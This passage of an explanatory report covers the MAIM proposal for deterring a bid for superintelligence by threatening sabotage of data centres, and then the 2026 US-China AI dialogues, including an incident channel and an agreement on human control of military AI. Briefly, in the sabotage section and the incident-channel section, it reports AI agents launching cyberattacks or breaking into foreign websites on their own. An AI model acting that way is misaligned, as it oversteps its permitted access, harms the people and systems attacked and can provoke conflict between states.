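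Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this balance already exists, because data centres are vulnerable and no great power would let another gain control over it. They want governments to make the balance more stable by stating in advance which actions would prompt which responses, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. The threat is meant to deter a bid for dominance, so it would not stop most of an ordinary compute buildup. They also favour making more AI chips at home.

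The threat works only if rivals can tell when a bid for superintelligence has begun. Satellites can see new buildings, but they cannot detect a breakthrough in algorithms, and a training run that could lead to superintelligence may look like any other from outside. A government could act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a commercial project if it acts on suspicion. Spies could learn more than satellites, and AI companies have not been hard to penetrate, but a rival would need to know a project's stage as well as its location.

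Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly, because a developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and resume work on other chips. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran's programme recovered, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, so the threatened government might doubt the threat and keep building. Some targets would also be in third countries. Bombing the data centres that Chinese companies rent in Johor, for example, would be an attack on Malaysia. A government that took the threat seriously would have good reason to bury or disperse its data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

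MAIM's milder steps are the easiest to defend. Covert interference with a training run is less likely to cause a war than an air strike, and fear of it could make governments more willing to accept inspections. But the victim might not be able to tell sabotage from an accident. The Straits Times reports that security specialists worry a government could mistake a cyberattack by a rogue AI agent for a deliberate attack by its rival. OpenAI's agents have already shown that such accidents can happen, and the threat of sabotage would make governments more likely to mistake them for deliberate attacks.

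### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have begun to address that danger. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, match closely except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". This was one item in an eight-point agreement that also reduced tariffs, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

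The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

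Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise in 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check the new understanding.

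The US and Chinese governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November. None of the commitments they have announced would limit chips, data centres or training runs. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. This fits Gan's finding about near-equals, although that finding concerns the time to respond, not the will to negotiate.

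Leaders in both countries also resist slowing down. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Chinese experts rejected new calls for restraint from Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development matters more than anything else. The experts were more open to cooperation on safety. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. If both countries required such reports from their own companies, they would have the information the new channel needs.
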